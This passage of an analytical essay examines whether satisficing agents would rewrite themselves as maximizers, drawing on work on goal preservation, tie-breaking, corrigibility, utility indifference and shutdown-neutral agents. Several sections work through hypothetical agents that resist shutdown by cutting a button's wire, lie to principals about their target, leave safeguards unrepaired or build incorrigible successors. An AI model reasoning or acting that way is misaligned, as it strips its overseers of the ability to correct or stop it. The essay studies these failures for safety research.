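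*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) works out how large such losses can become for an agent that accepts anything within a margin ε of the best. The agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. A loss of δ at step t then counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ today, so the agent may accept a loss as large as ε/γ^(t−1). With a margin of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1 unit of utility per step, everything from step 45 onward is worth less than the margin. The agent could therefore accept a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and achieves nothing afterward, even though it is much stricter than the paperclip satisficer. It measures its margin from the best option, so it would never settle for 9.5 clips when it could expect 900,000.

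### Do agents protect their goals?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the best-known reason to expect agents to guard their own design. He argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, he explains that changing an agent's goals changes all its future behavior, usually in ways that look terrible from the agent's present point of view. For example, an agent that loves books should be wary of a malicious suggestion that would make it want to burn them. He allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for retaliation to deter its enemies.

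Omohundro says that the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize that utility and not some other one. This reasoning is sound for a maximizer, but it gives a satisficer much weaker protection, because a satisficer isn't looking for the best way. It will reject a book-burner, or a staple maximizer that makes no clips, because such a successor falls below its target, but it won't reject a staple maximizer that makes enough clips first. The target also isn't part of the utility function, so even an agent that guarded its utility function perfectly could drop the target.

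Omohundro also uses a version of the exploitation argument that Bales sets out, and adds that a self-improving agent will look for and remove its own exploitable weaknesses, which would give a satisficer a reason to become a maximizer. But a satisfied satisficer can tolerate some exploitation. A trader who cheats it out of 0.3 expected clips leaves it with 9.2, which is still enough. It has a reason to change only if the losses would take it below 9.

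The difference between wanting and permitting also affects how well a barrier might work. Omohundro warns that if a modification serves a system's goals, the system will treat any barrier to it as a problem to solve, perhaps by building proxy agents. That warning applies to Sally, but a satisfied satisficer doesn't need to get past a lock on its code, because it already expects enough clips with the lock in place. It could still choose a plan that involves breaking the lock, but it has no motive to look for one.

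Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires even a maximizer to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent which abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it hasn't failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterward. They may be right about what rationality requires, but this doesn't alter the behavior of an agent with the realistic method of scoring, which evaluates the change before making it and uses the utility function it has at that moment. The satisficer's permission doesn't depend on the dispute either, since the satisficer can become a maximizer without abandoning its utility function.

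### Would it trust its successor?

The remaining premise is that the agent expects its maximizing successor to reach the target. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives a reason to question this premise. People worry that a more capable AI will have the wrong goals and be hard to stop, and Salib argues that an AI should have the same worry about an improved version of itself.

Salib begins with a paperclip AI that builds a more capable one with the same objective. If each system's objective counts only the clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a competitor for wire. It might instead rewrite its own code, so that only one system and one objective remain. Salib thinks this can fail too, because training can instill a goal that only resembles the intended one. An AI rewarded for making paperclips may value bending metal. If it retrains itself to be more productive, its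 successor may discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor makes more clips, but by the original's standards it is a disaster. In a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib added that such a successor wouldn't want to change back, since it would want to preserve its new goals.

This kind of error does occur. Salib cites an AI trained to open chests in an environment where keys were scarcer than chests. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, including the useless ones.

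*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, presents the opposing view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This gives an agent that already expects enough little reason to change. Salib's argument is more relevant here, because a successor with the wrong goal might make no paperclips, and even a satisficer cares about that.

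The expected payoff from becoming a maximizer is so large that the satisficer would accept the rewrite even if it strongly doubted that its goal would survive. Let r be the probability that the successor still values paperclips, and suppose it makes none otherwise. Becoming a maximizer is then worth r × 900,000 expected paperclips, which meets the satisficer's threshold of 9 as long as r is at least one in 100,000. The agent could therefore be 99.99% sure that its goal would be lost and still accept.

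Distrust of the successor matters more when the satisficer has less to gain from being replaced. Suppose there is only enough wire for twelve clips. If the successor keeps its goal, it makes all twelve with probability 0.90, for an average of 10.8. The satisficer now needs r to be at least 9/10.8, or about 83%, so a moderate worry of the kind Salib describes would be enough to make it refuse replacement. His argument therefore holds when the successor could do only slightly better, but fails when it could do vastly better, which is the case that worries safety researchers.

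His argument also applies best to systems that improve themselves through further training, as he acknowledges. The paperclip satisficer has an explicit utility function and an explicit rule for using it. To become a maximizer, it only needs to replace "accept anything worth at least 9" with "take whatever is worth most", which requires no retraining. A system whose goals are spread across billions of learned parameters may have no such rule to edit, and r could be much lower for it.

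Even a system with readable code can't be certain about its successor. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper by Omohundro, argues that an agent will be surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of its copies' commitment. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that self-reference limits how reliably a system can check proposed changes to itself, unless designers restrict the changes and the computation involved. But the satisficer requires only an average of at least 9, so it can accept a successor without certainty or proof.

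### Why contentment is not a reason to stay

A reader asked Armstrong whether a satisficer that already expected enough to meet its target would be satisfied to remain one. He replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. If remaining one were always enough, he said, the agent would be content to do so forever and would never get anything done.

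The first part of this reply is correct, but the second confuses staying the same with doing nothing. The paperclip agent can keep its code and still run its machine, from which it expects 9.5 clips. The reader was right that the agent would be content to stay as it is, and it would be equally content to become a maximizer, because being content here only means that an option meets the target. Another commenter rightly conceded that a satisficer above its target has no incentive to become a maximizer, but added that satisficers would often be below their targets.

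Another reader tried to show that the agent's concern for the future would make it prefer to remain a satisficer. Suppose it can have twenty clips for certain, or a 90% chance of an astronomically large number. Both options meet the target of 9, but the certain twenty will continue to meet it, whereas the gamble may leave the agent with nothing. The reader therefore thought that a satisficer should prefer the safe option and avoid becoming an agent that gambles.

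Armstrong answered that a satisficer has no motive to go on satisficing. Its rule requires an action that meets the target now, and both actions do. He had tried to design a "continuously satisficing agent" that would also care about meeting the target later, and couldn't get it to work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the target, any new information is a risk. The paperclip agent expects 9.5 clips today, but if it looked at the machine it might find a jam, and its expectation would drop to zero. It would be safest to blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expectation could then never fall.

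## How ties between modifications are broken

When a satisfied satisficer can either stay as it is or become a maximizer, its target doesn't determine which it does, so the outcome depends on its tie-breaking rule. If two satisficers have the same utility function, target and forecasts but different tie-breaking rules, one could become a maximizer while the other runs a single paperclip machine.

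### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of decision "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". People pick when their preferences are symmetrical and they take something anyway, whereas they choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, cites their example of a supermarket shopper who may have no reason to take one can of soup instead of the identical can beside it. Picking is often sensible because, as Sunstein observes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, it is easier and simpler than choosing.

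The abstract in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1978) criticizes theorists for usually introducing indifference to complete a ranking of options without examining it further. That does little harm when the options are soup cans, but Ullmann-Margalit points out in *Opting* that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the symmetry of the preferences. Someone facing two identical doors, with a treasure behind one, has to pick even though a great deal depends on the result.

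The paperclip agent's position is stranger because it knows what is behind each door and which prize is larger. Tucker still gives a reason to call its choice picking. A simple utilitarian who can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack has one reason, the 50 units, which justifies either gift and also justifies withholding the other. Tucker finds the same structure in satisficing, even though the options there are not equally good. For the paperclip agent, the single reason is that an option yields at least nine expected clips.

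Ullmann-Margalit places picking at one end of a scale and "opting" at the other. A person opts when she knowingly makes a decision that transforms her and that she cannot take back, such as leaving a throne or a religious order. The rewrite has features of both. The agent has no reason to prefer it, yet it changes how the agent will make every later decision. (It isn't quite opting, which changes a person's beliefs and desires. The maximizer keeps the satisficer's beliefs and its utility function.)

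Stone (2011) argues in *The Concept of Picking* that a person whose reasons don't single out an option falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Champagne objects to explaining picks by hidden influences, such as sunlight that makes one bowl of food more noticeable, because a decision caused that way would no longer be a pick. That dispute is about human freedom, but in a program some line of code has to return one of the options, and a designer can read or rewrite that line.

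### Search order

A satisficer can take the first acceptable option it finds. Vaniver, commenting on Armstrong's 2015 post *Defining a limited satisficer*, argued that a well-specified satisficer needs a utility function, a threshold and a proposal sequence, which is the order in which it considers possible solutions. The agent scores the solutions one at a time and stops at the first that reaches the threshold, so anyone who knows all three can work out exactly what it will do.

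An agent that takes the first acceptable option it considers becomes a maximizer if it considers that modification before any other acceptable option. Suppose the paperclip agent's options are, in order, doing nothing, running its machine and becoming a maximizer. It rejects doing nothing and runs the machine without considering the modification. If the last two options are swapped, it becomes a maximizer without considering the machine. If the machine is worn, running it is worth only 8.5, which is too low to accept. The agent then becomes a maximizer even in the original order, unless the designer has put another acceptable option, such as replacing the worn part, before the modification.

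Vaniver proposed that the agent consider options in order of effort and harmful side effects, starting with the lowest. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. A mission to destroy the sun would come so late that the agent would almost certainly never reach it. Another commenter warned that if the order is left to chance, and making ten paperclips differs only slightly from making ten paperclips and killing all humans, the agent may take whichever its search finds first.

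Vaniver allows each proposal to depend on the scores of earlier ones rather than come from a fixed list. Many practical searches work this way, for example by looking near their best result so far. Such a search tends toward high-scoring options and may find the maximizer early. In the extreme case, an agent that considered its options from the highest expected utility downward would always take the best one. It would act as a maximizer without changing its code, while still stopping at the first acceptable option.

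### Uniform random choice

An agent could instead list its acceptable options and draw one at random, with equal probability. If k options are acceptable and m of them lead to a maximizer, it becomes a maximizer with probability m/k. This probability is 50% if the only acceptable options are staying as it is and being rewritten as a maximizer, and 5% if that rewrite is the only one of 20 acceptable options that leads to a maximizer. Searching in a random order and taking the first acceptable option gives the same probabilities, because each acceptable option is equally likely to come first.

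These probabilities depend on how the designer counts options. If there are ten ways to write the maximizer's code and each counts separately, an agent whose only other option is to stay as it is becomes a maximizer with probability 10/11. Arbital's *Other-izing* adds that the agent can also randomize between plans. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98 may accept a small chance of following a worthless policy instead. Similarly, the paperclip agent could run its machine with probability 0.95 and otherwise do nothing, for an average of 9.025 clips. Every slightly different probability gives another acceptable option, so there are infinitely many, and "uniform" has no definite meaning until the designer decides how to weight them.

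In 2022, Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a theorem that covers satisficers that choose at random among good-enough outcomes. Their smallest example has three outcomes in a game of Pac-Man. Group A contains one outcome and group B the other two. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The satisficer has a threshold of 3, so it chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

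| Utilities of the two outcomes in B | Utility of the outcome in A | Probability that a maximizer ends in B | Probability that the satisficer ends in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The satisficer favors B in two of the six cases and is evenly split between A and B in the other four. Averaged over all six, it ends in B two-thirds of the time, as the maximizer does.

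The general theorem applies when B contains n copies of A, which roughly means that swapping outcomes can turn A into n separate parts of B. For any set of utilities, at least n times as many ways of assigning them to the outcomes make the satisficer more likely to end in B as make it more likely to end in A. The same is true of maximizers, utility minimizers, and any other agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.

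For modifications, this suggests that a satisficer picking at random will often choose a successor from the larger group. Its present design is only one of many options, so it will probably change. It doesn't follow that it will become a maximizer, because the theorem counts assignments of utility, and the paperclip agent has one fixed utility function. To apply the theorem, someone would also have to show that the outcomes available through maximizing successors contain several copies of those available through the others. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent whose choice depends on an option's place in a sequence or on whether the option is its present design.

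### Least effort

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong writes that many people picture a satisficer as an agent that reaches its goal with as little effort and as little disturbance to the world as possible. One way to build in part of this is to make the agent break ties by effort, so that it takes the easiest of the options that reach its target.

Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer may find it easier to rewrite itself as a maximizer than to carry out a complicated plan. This rule completes his argument, because a satisficer that is indifferent between the two will choose the easier one.

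The result then depends on whose effort counts. Suppose running the machine would take the agent 100 units of effort. Editing its own code would take 1 unit, after which its successor would use 10,000,000 units making clips. If the agent counts only its effort before the change, it compares 1 with 100 and rewrites itself. If it also counts its successor's effort, it compares 10,000,001 with 100 and stays as it is. Whether it builds a maximizing helper agent likewise depends on whether it counts the helper's effort.

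Even the narrow count doesn't always lead to a rewrite. If the machine needs only the press of a button, which takes half a unit of effort, the agent presses the button. Armstrong's claim is about an agent with a complicated plan, which has the most effort to save by handing its task to a successor. A least-effort satisficer with a narrow count is therefore most likely to become a maximizer on laborious tasks, which are also the ones people would most like to delegate.

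Effort is also a poor measure of harm. A commenter in the same thread pointed out the unstated assumption that interfering with the outside world takes effort, but the easiest way to get wire might be to strip it from a neighbor's fence. Vaniver's ordering deals with this by counting side effects as well as effort, but someone then has to define and measure the side effects.

A strict least-effort rule also reintroduces optimization. Under Vaniver's ideal rule, the agent minimizes n(x), a measure of effort and side effects, subject to u(x) being above the threshold. An agent that solved this problem exactly might compute for years to reduce n(x) by one more unit, unless the computing itself counted as effort. To keep the agent computationally simple, Vaniver suggests that its proposals should only *generally* increase in effort. An agent using this rough ordering may come across the rewrite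 before an easier way to make nine clips.

### Keeping the present design

An agent can also break ties in favor of its current design and change only if a modification is strictly better. People do something similar out of habit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand can. The shopper adopted this habit because they have no preference among the cans. An agent with this rule likewise keeps its design without preferring it, so the rule differs from a preference for the cap.

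Whether the rule prevents modification into a maximizer depends on what "better" means. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would bring more expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search for proofs. The meliorizer also changes only for higher expected utility, but it doesn't require proof.

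Neither design would keep the paperclip agent from becoming a maximizer, because both compare expected utility. Requiring a strict improvement only rules out changes that tie with the current design, and becoming a maximizer would enormously increase the expected number of clips. The Gödel machine would also have to prove that the rewrite was an improvement, which might take a long time or be impossible, but the increase in expected clips would count in favor of the change.

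If the agent compares its own pass-or-fail scores (the 1 or 0 of the step function g), staying a satisficer and becoming a maximizer tie at 1. The rewrite isn't strictly better, so the agent stays a satisficer. The table applies the strict rule to three measures, using the figures from the running example.

| What must be strictly higher | Situation | Staying | Becoming a maximizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
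| E(U) | Good machine | 9.5 | 900,000 | Becomes a maximizer |
| Pass-or-fail score | Good machine | 1 | 1 | Stays |
| Pass-or-fail score | Worn machine | 0 | 1 | Becomes a maximizer |
| E(min(U, 9)) | Maximizer succeeds with probability 0.90 | 8.55 | 8.10 | Stays |
| E(min(U, 9)) | Maximizer succeeds with probability 0.99 | 8.55 | 8.91 | Becomes a maximizer |

With the pass-or-fail score, the rule keeps a satisfied satisficer from changing its design, but an unsatisfied one like Sally, who expects to miss her target, would still change. With the capped utility, the rule makes no difference in either case because there is no tie to break.

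The measure also matters for small changes. Suppose the agent can't make itself a maximizer in one step but can raise its target by one clip at a time. A meliorizer would accept each increase that brought more expected clips, and might raise its target from 9 to 10 and eventually to a million. Ullmann-Margalit calls the human equivalent "drifting", in which a person makes a series of small decisions and sees only afterward that together they set the course of their life. An agent that uses the pass-or-fail score has no reason to take the first step, because a target of 10 scores no better than a target of 9 by its present standard.

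Another advantage of keeping the present design over picking at random is that the agent also keeps its tie-breaking rule, which is part of the design. An agent that picks at random may pick a successor that breaks ties differently. But the designer has to say what counts as a change. If building a maximizing helper agent counts as an ordinary action, the satisficer can build one without changing its own code.

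### One-way drift

The maximizer would refuse to change back, but a satisficer that stays as it is may face the same decision many times. Let p be the probability that it picks the maximizer on any one occasion. It is still a satisficer after one occasion with probability 1 − p, after two with probability (1 − p)², and after n with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one of 20 equally likely options is a maximizer, p is 0.05. The agent then has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of still being a satisficer after 50 occasions, and it is more likely than not to have changed by the 14th. For a 90% chance of remaining a satisficer through all 50, p would have to be about 0.002, or one maximizer in 475 options.

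The formula assumes that the occasions are independent and that p stays the same. An agent that makes a fresh random draw each time might come close to this. An agent with a fixed search order does not, because it gets the same result whenever it searches the same options. Suppose a designer knows only that all 20 options are acceptable and that the maximizer is equally likely to be anywhere in the search order. The agent then has a 95% chance of still being a satisficer after one occasion, and the same chance after 50. Even an agent that draws randomly can remain a satisficer for a long time if p falls quickly enough. If p is 1/4 on the first occasion, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the agent has an even chance of never becoming a maximizer.

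Repeated random picking can also lead to other stable designs. Suppose one of the 20 options is the maximizer and another is a satisficer that keeps its present design unless a change earns a strictly better pass-or-fail score. The other 18 are satisficers that keep picking at random from the same list. After 50 occasions, the chance that the agent is still picking at random is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Otherwise, it is equally likely to have become the maximizer or the satisficer that keeps its design. If it has become that satisficer, it will stay one as long as it expects to reach its target. A designer could therefore make the agent less likely to become a maximizer by adding more satisficers of this kind to the list.

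People facing an irrevocable decision can sometimes make it reversible. Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking the decision into smaller steps, as when a couple live together before marrying or an academic teaches abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. A satisficer could safely try out being a maximizer only if the return to its old design were outside its control, because during the trial it would expect far more clips from canceling the return than from allowing it.

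### Near-optimal agents

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak prove in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that self-modification can also make a nearly optimal agent exponentially worse. The agent accepts anything within a margin ε of the best, and its permitted loss at step t is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, that loss doubles about every seven steps until it reaches the most the agent can lose. The loss grows faster if the agent discounts the future more heavily.

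Other kinds of imperfection don't have this effect. The paper also considers an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function. If the error is at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the agent loses no more than 0.2 by the correct utility function, however long it runs. Such an agent always takes what it regards as the best option, so it never knowingly chooses a worse successor. The agent with a margin can knowingly do so, as a satisficer can.

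This deterioration differs from the satisficer's one-way drift. The chance of remaining a satisficer shrinks exponentially with the number of picks, whereas the loss the theorem permits grows exponentially with delay and can all come from a single modification at the first step. The theorem has no tie-breaking rule. It gives the worst case, in which the agent picks the most damaging successor its margin allows. The three researchers note that not every such agent will perform this badly. An agent that kept its current design unless a change strictly increased expected utility would reject a successor whose only effect was to waste utility later.

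They also measure deterioration by the agent's original utility function, so a paperclip satisficer that becomes a maximizer hasn't deteriorated by that measure, even though it has lost its cap.

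## Whether the indifference makes an agent correctable or dangerous

If an agent doesn't mind being rewritten, its principals, the people entitled to direct and correct it, can fix mistakes in its goals without a struggle. But the agent also wouldn't mind if a stranger rewrote it, or if it built a machine that nobody could stop.

### The conditions for corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have an incentive by default to resist. As Omohundro argued, a maximizer resists a change of goal because the new goal looks bad by its present one. It resists even if it knows that its programmers meant it to have the new goal all along.

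A corrigible agent has to meet at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. It may therefore create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

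The same paper gives a narrower list of five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of this list as the definition of corrigibility.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has no incentive to resist correction, rather than one that would like to resist but can't. At first sight, the satisfied satisficer is such an agent. Suppose the principals want to fit its machine with a safer, slower controller that lowers the expected output from 9.5 clips to 9.1. A clip maximizer would count this as a loss of 0.4 clips, but the satisficer finds the new controller acceptable. It also has no motive to hide anything from the principals, since being found out would be no worse by its rule.

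This covers only the easier half of the first two conditions. If the principals can't find the file that stores the target, the agent expects 9.5 clips whether it shows them the file or says nothing. A lie that leaves it with at least nine expected clips is as acceptable to it as the truth. The agent therefore tolerates correction but has no reason to help with it, and whether it is honest depends on how it breaks ties.

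The agent does worse on the third condition. Suppose a wire comes loose inside the shutdown button. The agent expects 9.4 clips if it takes the time to fix the wire and 9.5 if it doesn't, and both are enough. It could also strip the wire out and bend it into one more clip.

The indifference most directly violates the fourth condition, which forbids the agent from creating an incorrigible successor. A clip maximizer is incorrigible because it would resist being changed back. The satisficer judges a successor only by how many clips it will make, so it has no reason to pass a shutdown button on to the next version of itself.

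### A lopsided tolerance

Whether the agent tolerates a correction also depends on the direction of the change. The table shows how the paperclip satisficer, with its target of 9, evaluates five possible changes.

| Proposed change | Expected clips | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A safer, slower controller | 9.1 | Permits |
| A rewrite as a maximizer | 900,000 | Permits |
| A rewrite as a staple maximizer that makes ten clips first | 10 | Permits |
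| A new target, after which the machine stops at five clips | 5 | Rejects |
| A shutdown partway through the job | 4 | Rejects |

The agent lets anyone raise its target to a million clips but won't let its own principals lower it to five. This is the opposite of what safety requires, since principals who are worried about an agent will usually want it to do less.

The agent rejects a correction if it expects fewer than nine clips to result, whatever target the correction writes into its code. If the principals lowered its target from 9 to 5 and the new version would still run the machine to the end, the agent would still expect 9.5 clips and could accept the change. It is far more tolerant of correction than a maximizer, which would refuse any change that left it with fewer than 900,000 expected clips.

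Below nine, the agent may do more than disapprove. Let q be the probability that the principals will shut it down partway, leaving four clips. If it does nothing about this, it expects

(1 − q) × 9.5 + q × 4 = 9.5 − 5.5q

clips, which is at least 9 only if q is no more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the risk of a shutdown is higher than that, the agent is no longer satisfied and needs a plan that gets it back to 9. It might cut the button's wire, talk the principals out of pressing it, or become a maximizer that can evade them. The agent therefore stops being indifferent just when its principals become likely to intervene.

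Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that discussions of shutdown often overlook how the request itself affects an agent's choice. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it has found in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an artificial agent that cares about human preferences can treat a request to shut down as a sign that carrying on would end badly. This is a fair point about agents with broad goals, but it doesn't help with the paperclip satisficer, whose utility counts only clips. It learns from the request only that its clips are in danger. It might comply if a designer gave it a utility function that also counted harm to people, but the improvement would come from the utility function, not from satisficing.

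### Clips expected and clips in the drawer

The agent that rejects a shutdown does so because its clips don't exist yet. Suppose instead that the machine has finished and ten clips are lying in a locked drawer. A shutdown now leaves ten clips, so the agent can accept it. It can also accept a new target of five clips, or of none, because no change to the agent will destroy the ten it has made.

The satisficer applies its target to the expected number of clips, so it doesn't have to be certain that the drawer holds ten. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the drawer is empty, it still expects 9.5 clips and can still accept a shutdown. A capped-utility maximizer in the same position would have a reason to stay switched on and guard the drawer, so the satisficer is easier to switch off in this respect.

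A designer could use this indifference by adding a timer that turns the agent off when the job is done. The agent would have no motive to disable the timer, though its rule would not forbid that either. The timer works only for jobs that end. An agent that has to keep nine clips in stock from week to week is never finished, so a shutdown always threatens its target.

A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought agents that stop were important enough to need a name, and had called them "stopping superintelligences". The satisficer with ten clips in its drawer doesn't quite fit that name, because it may stop but may also become a maximizer. A rewrite threatens its finished clips no more than a shutdown does. It therefore accepts correction more readily after the job than during it, along with any other change.

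### Paying an agent to accept correction

Some researchers have tried to build indifference into agents. Armstrong proposed the best-known method, called utility indifference, in 2010. It compensates the agent for being shut down or changed, so the agent has nothing to gain by preventing either.

Soares and colleagues analyze a version for a maximizer with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent has only the ten-clip machine and expects 9.5 clips if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it, the agent switches from its normal utility, U_N, to a shutdown utility, U_S, which is 1 if it shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. The agent therefore loses 8.5 whenever somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 100, the agent instead has a reason to get somebody to press the button, and it might do something alarming to bring this about.

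The solution is to add a compensating term f after a press:

f = E(U_N if nobody presses) − E(U_S if somebody presses) = 9.5 − 1 = 8.5.

A press is now worth 1 + 8.5 = 9.5, the same as no press. Nothing the agent does after the press can change f, so it still shuts down to gain 1.

Unlike a satisfied satisficer, this agent shuts down however few clips that leaves, because the compensation makes up the difference, and it won't give up any clips to influence the button. If tampering with the button uses up a tenth of a clip, the agent's score falls from 9.5 to 9.4 whether or not anyone presses it, so a maximizer leaves the button alone. The satisficer can use up to half a clip on tampering and still have enough.

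The compensation has to be calculated at the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the compensation equals whatever the agent would expect from the point where it reaches the button. An agent that could do better by never reaching that point may still have an incentive to go around it, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests instead compensating the agent with what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

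Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend the idea beyond shutdown to cases such as an agent that moves from one reward function to another and behaves beforehand as if it didn't expect the change. To illustrate the general difficulty, they describe a concert robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. When its reward covers both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. One remedy bases the reward for drinks on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change that, so the robot no longer has a reason to do it.

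Utility indifference fails on the fourth condition, however, and in one respect it does worse than the satisficer. Suppose the agent is building a helper, and adding a stop switch would reduce clip production by a tenth of a clip. The satisficer finds the helper acceptable with or without the switch, but the compensated agent strictly prefers to leave it out. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the reduction and however badly a helper that won't stop scores on U_S. Because the agent is compensated even if a shutdown goes wrong, it has no incentive to make a shutdown go well. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still leads agents to act on incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

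They also found an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 units of utility on heads and none on tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. Since the agent values a press at whatever it expects without one, it now values tails at 10 too, and so expects 10 from the toss. It therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely.

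### Neutrality about when shutdown comes

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible future, and its length is how long the agent runs before it shuts down. The agent would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

Thorstad describes the problem Thornley is trying to solve as narrower than corrigibility. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, try neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. It isn't required to repair safeguards.

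Thornley's main example also involves paperclips. An agent that allows shutdown makes one clip, then shuts down with probability 0.9. If it stays on, it makes two more, so its expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An agent that resists doesn't make the first clip, but its chance of an early shutdown falls to 0.1, so its expected total is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
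| Maximizer | Resists |
| Satisficer with a target of 1 | Permits both |
| Satisficer with a target of 1.5 | Resists |
| Thornley's agent | Allows shutdown |

Thornley's agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields one clip and resisting yields none. If it comes late, allowing it yields three clips and resisting yields two. Allowing is better in both cases, and the agent ignores that resisting makes the late shutdown more likely. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up clips to shift probability between earlier and later shutdowns.

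He argues that having no preference leads to refusing to pay, using the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavor you get. If you have no preference among the flavors and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you keep the dollar.

The paperclip satisficer also has no preference between staying and being replaced, but it may still give up clips to resist shutdown, because it is indifferent to losses within its half clip of slack. If blocking the shutdown button reduces its expected clips from 9.5 to 9.2, it has no preference between blocking the button and leaving it alone. Thornley's agent lacks preferences only about *when* it shuts down. It still wants every clip it can get within a given length of time, so it is unwilling to give up any to resist shutdown.

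The guarantee holds only when resisting leaves the agent with less time or energy for making clips, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case. One exception is an agent that blocks its only shutdown button by accident, because the most convenient place to build its factory is on top of the button. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

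Thornley's answer on successors is less secure. A neutral agent might create new agents to help with its work, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for the agent to get a helper is to copy itself, and the copy would also be neutral. He concedes, however, that a neutral agent might build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss turns out favorably. In his example, the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs a dollar. The neutral agent still offers more assurance than the satisficer, which has no reason to prefer a copy of itself to a maximizer.

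Thornley sees another advantage over Armstrong's method. Armstrong's agent has no reason to keep itself able to respond to the button, because it behaves as if it were certain that it won't be shut down, whereas Thornley's agent behaves as if it couldn't affect the chances of shutdown. Designers can also train agents to be neutral, while Armstrong's method specifies a utility function but not how to instil it. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that agents trained to be neutral were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in unfamiliar tests.

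*The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's earlier post on the subject, set out to find preferences that would keep agents both shutdownable and useful. Neutrality is most open to criticism on usefulness. In one of Thornley's own cases, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or $2 by theft, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterward. The chance of an early shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. The neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. The user's expected gain is then about $3 instead of about $100. Thornley replies that people can at least shut this agent down and retrain it.

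Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a tax evader who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. In a small grid world where pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, a neutral agent sometimes passes up the longer game, and designers can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game. Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by saying that the tax evader prefers freedom to jail, while the neutral agent has no preference for a longer game. But the user may well prefer a longer game, so the loss in performance remains.

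### Helpers, hidden maximizers and strangers

The satisficer's rule has neither of these protections, so a satisfied satisficer can lead to something dangerous in several ways. The most obvious is by rewriting itself, and repeated chances to do so can cause one-way drift.

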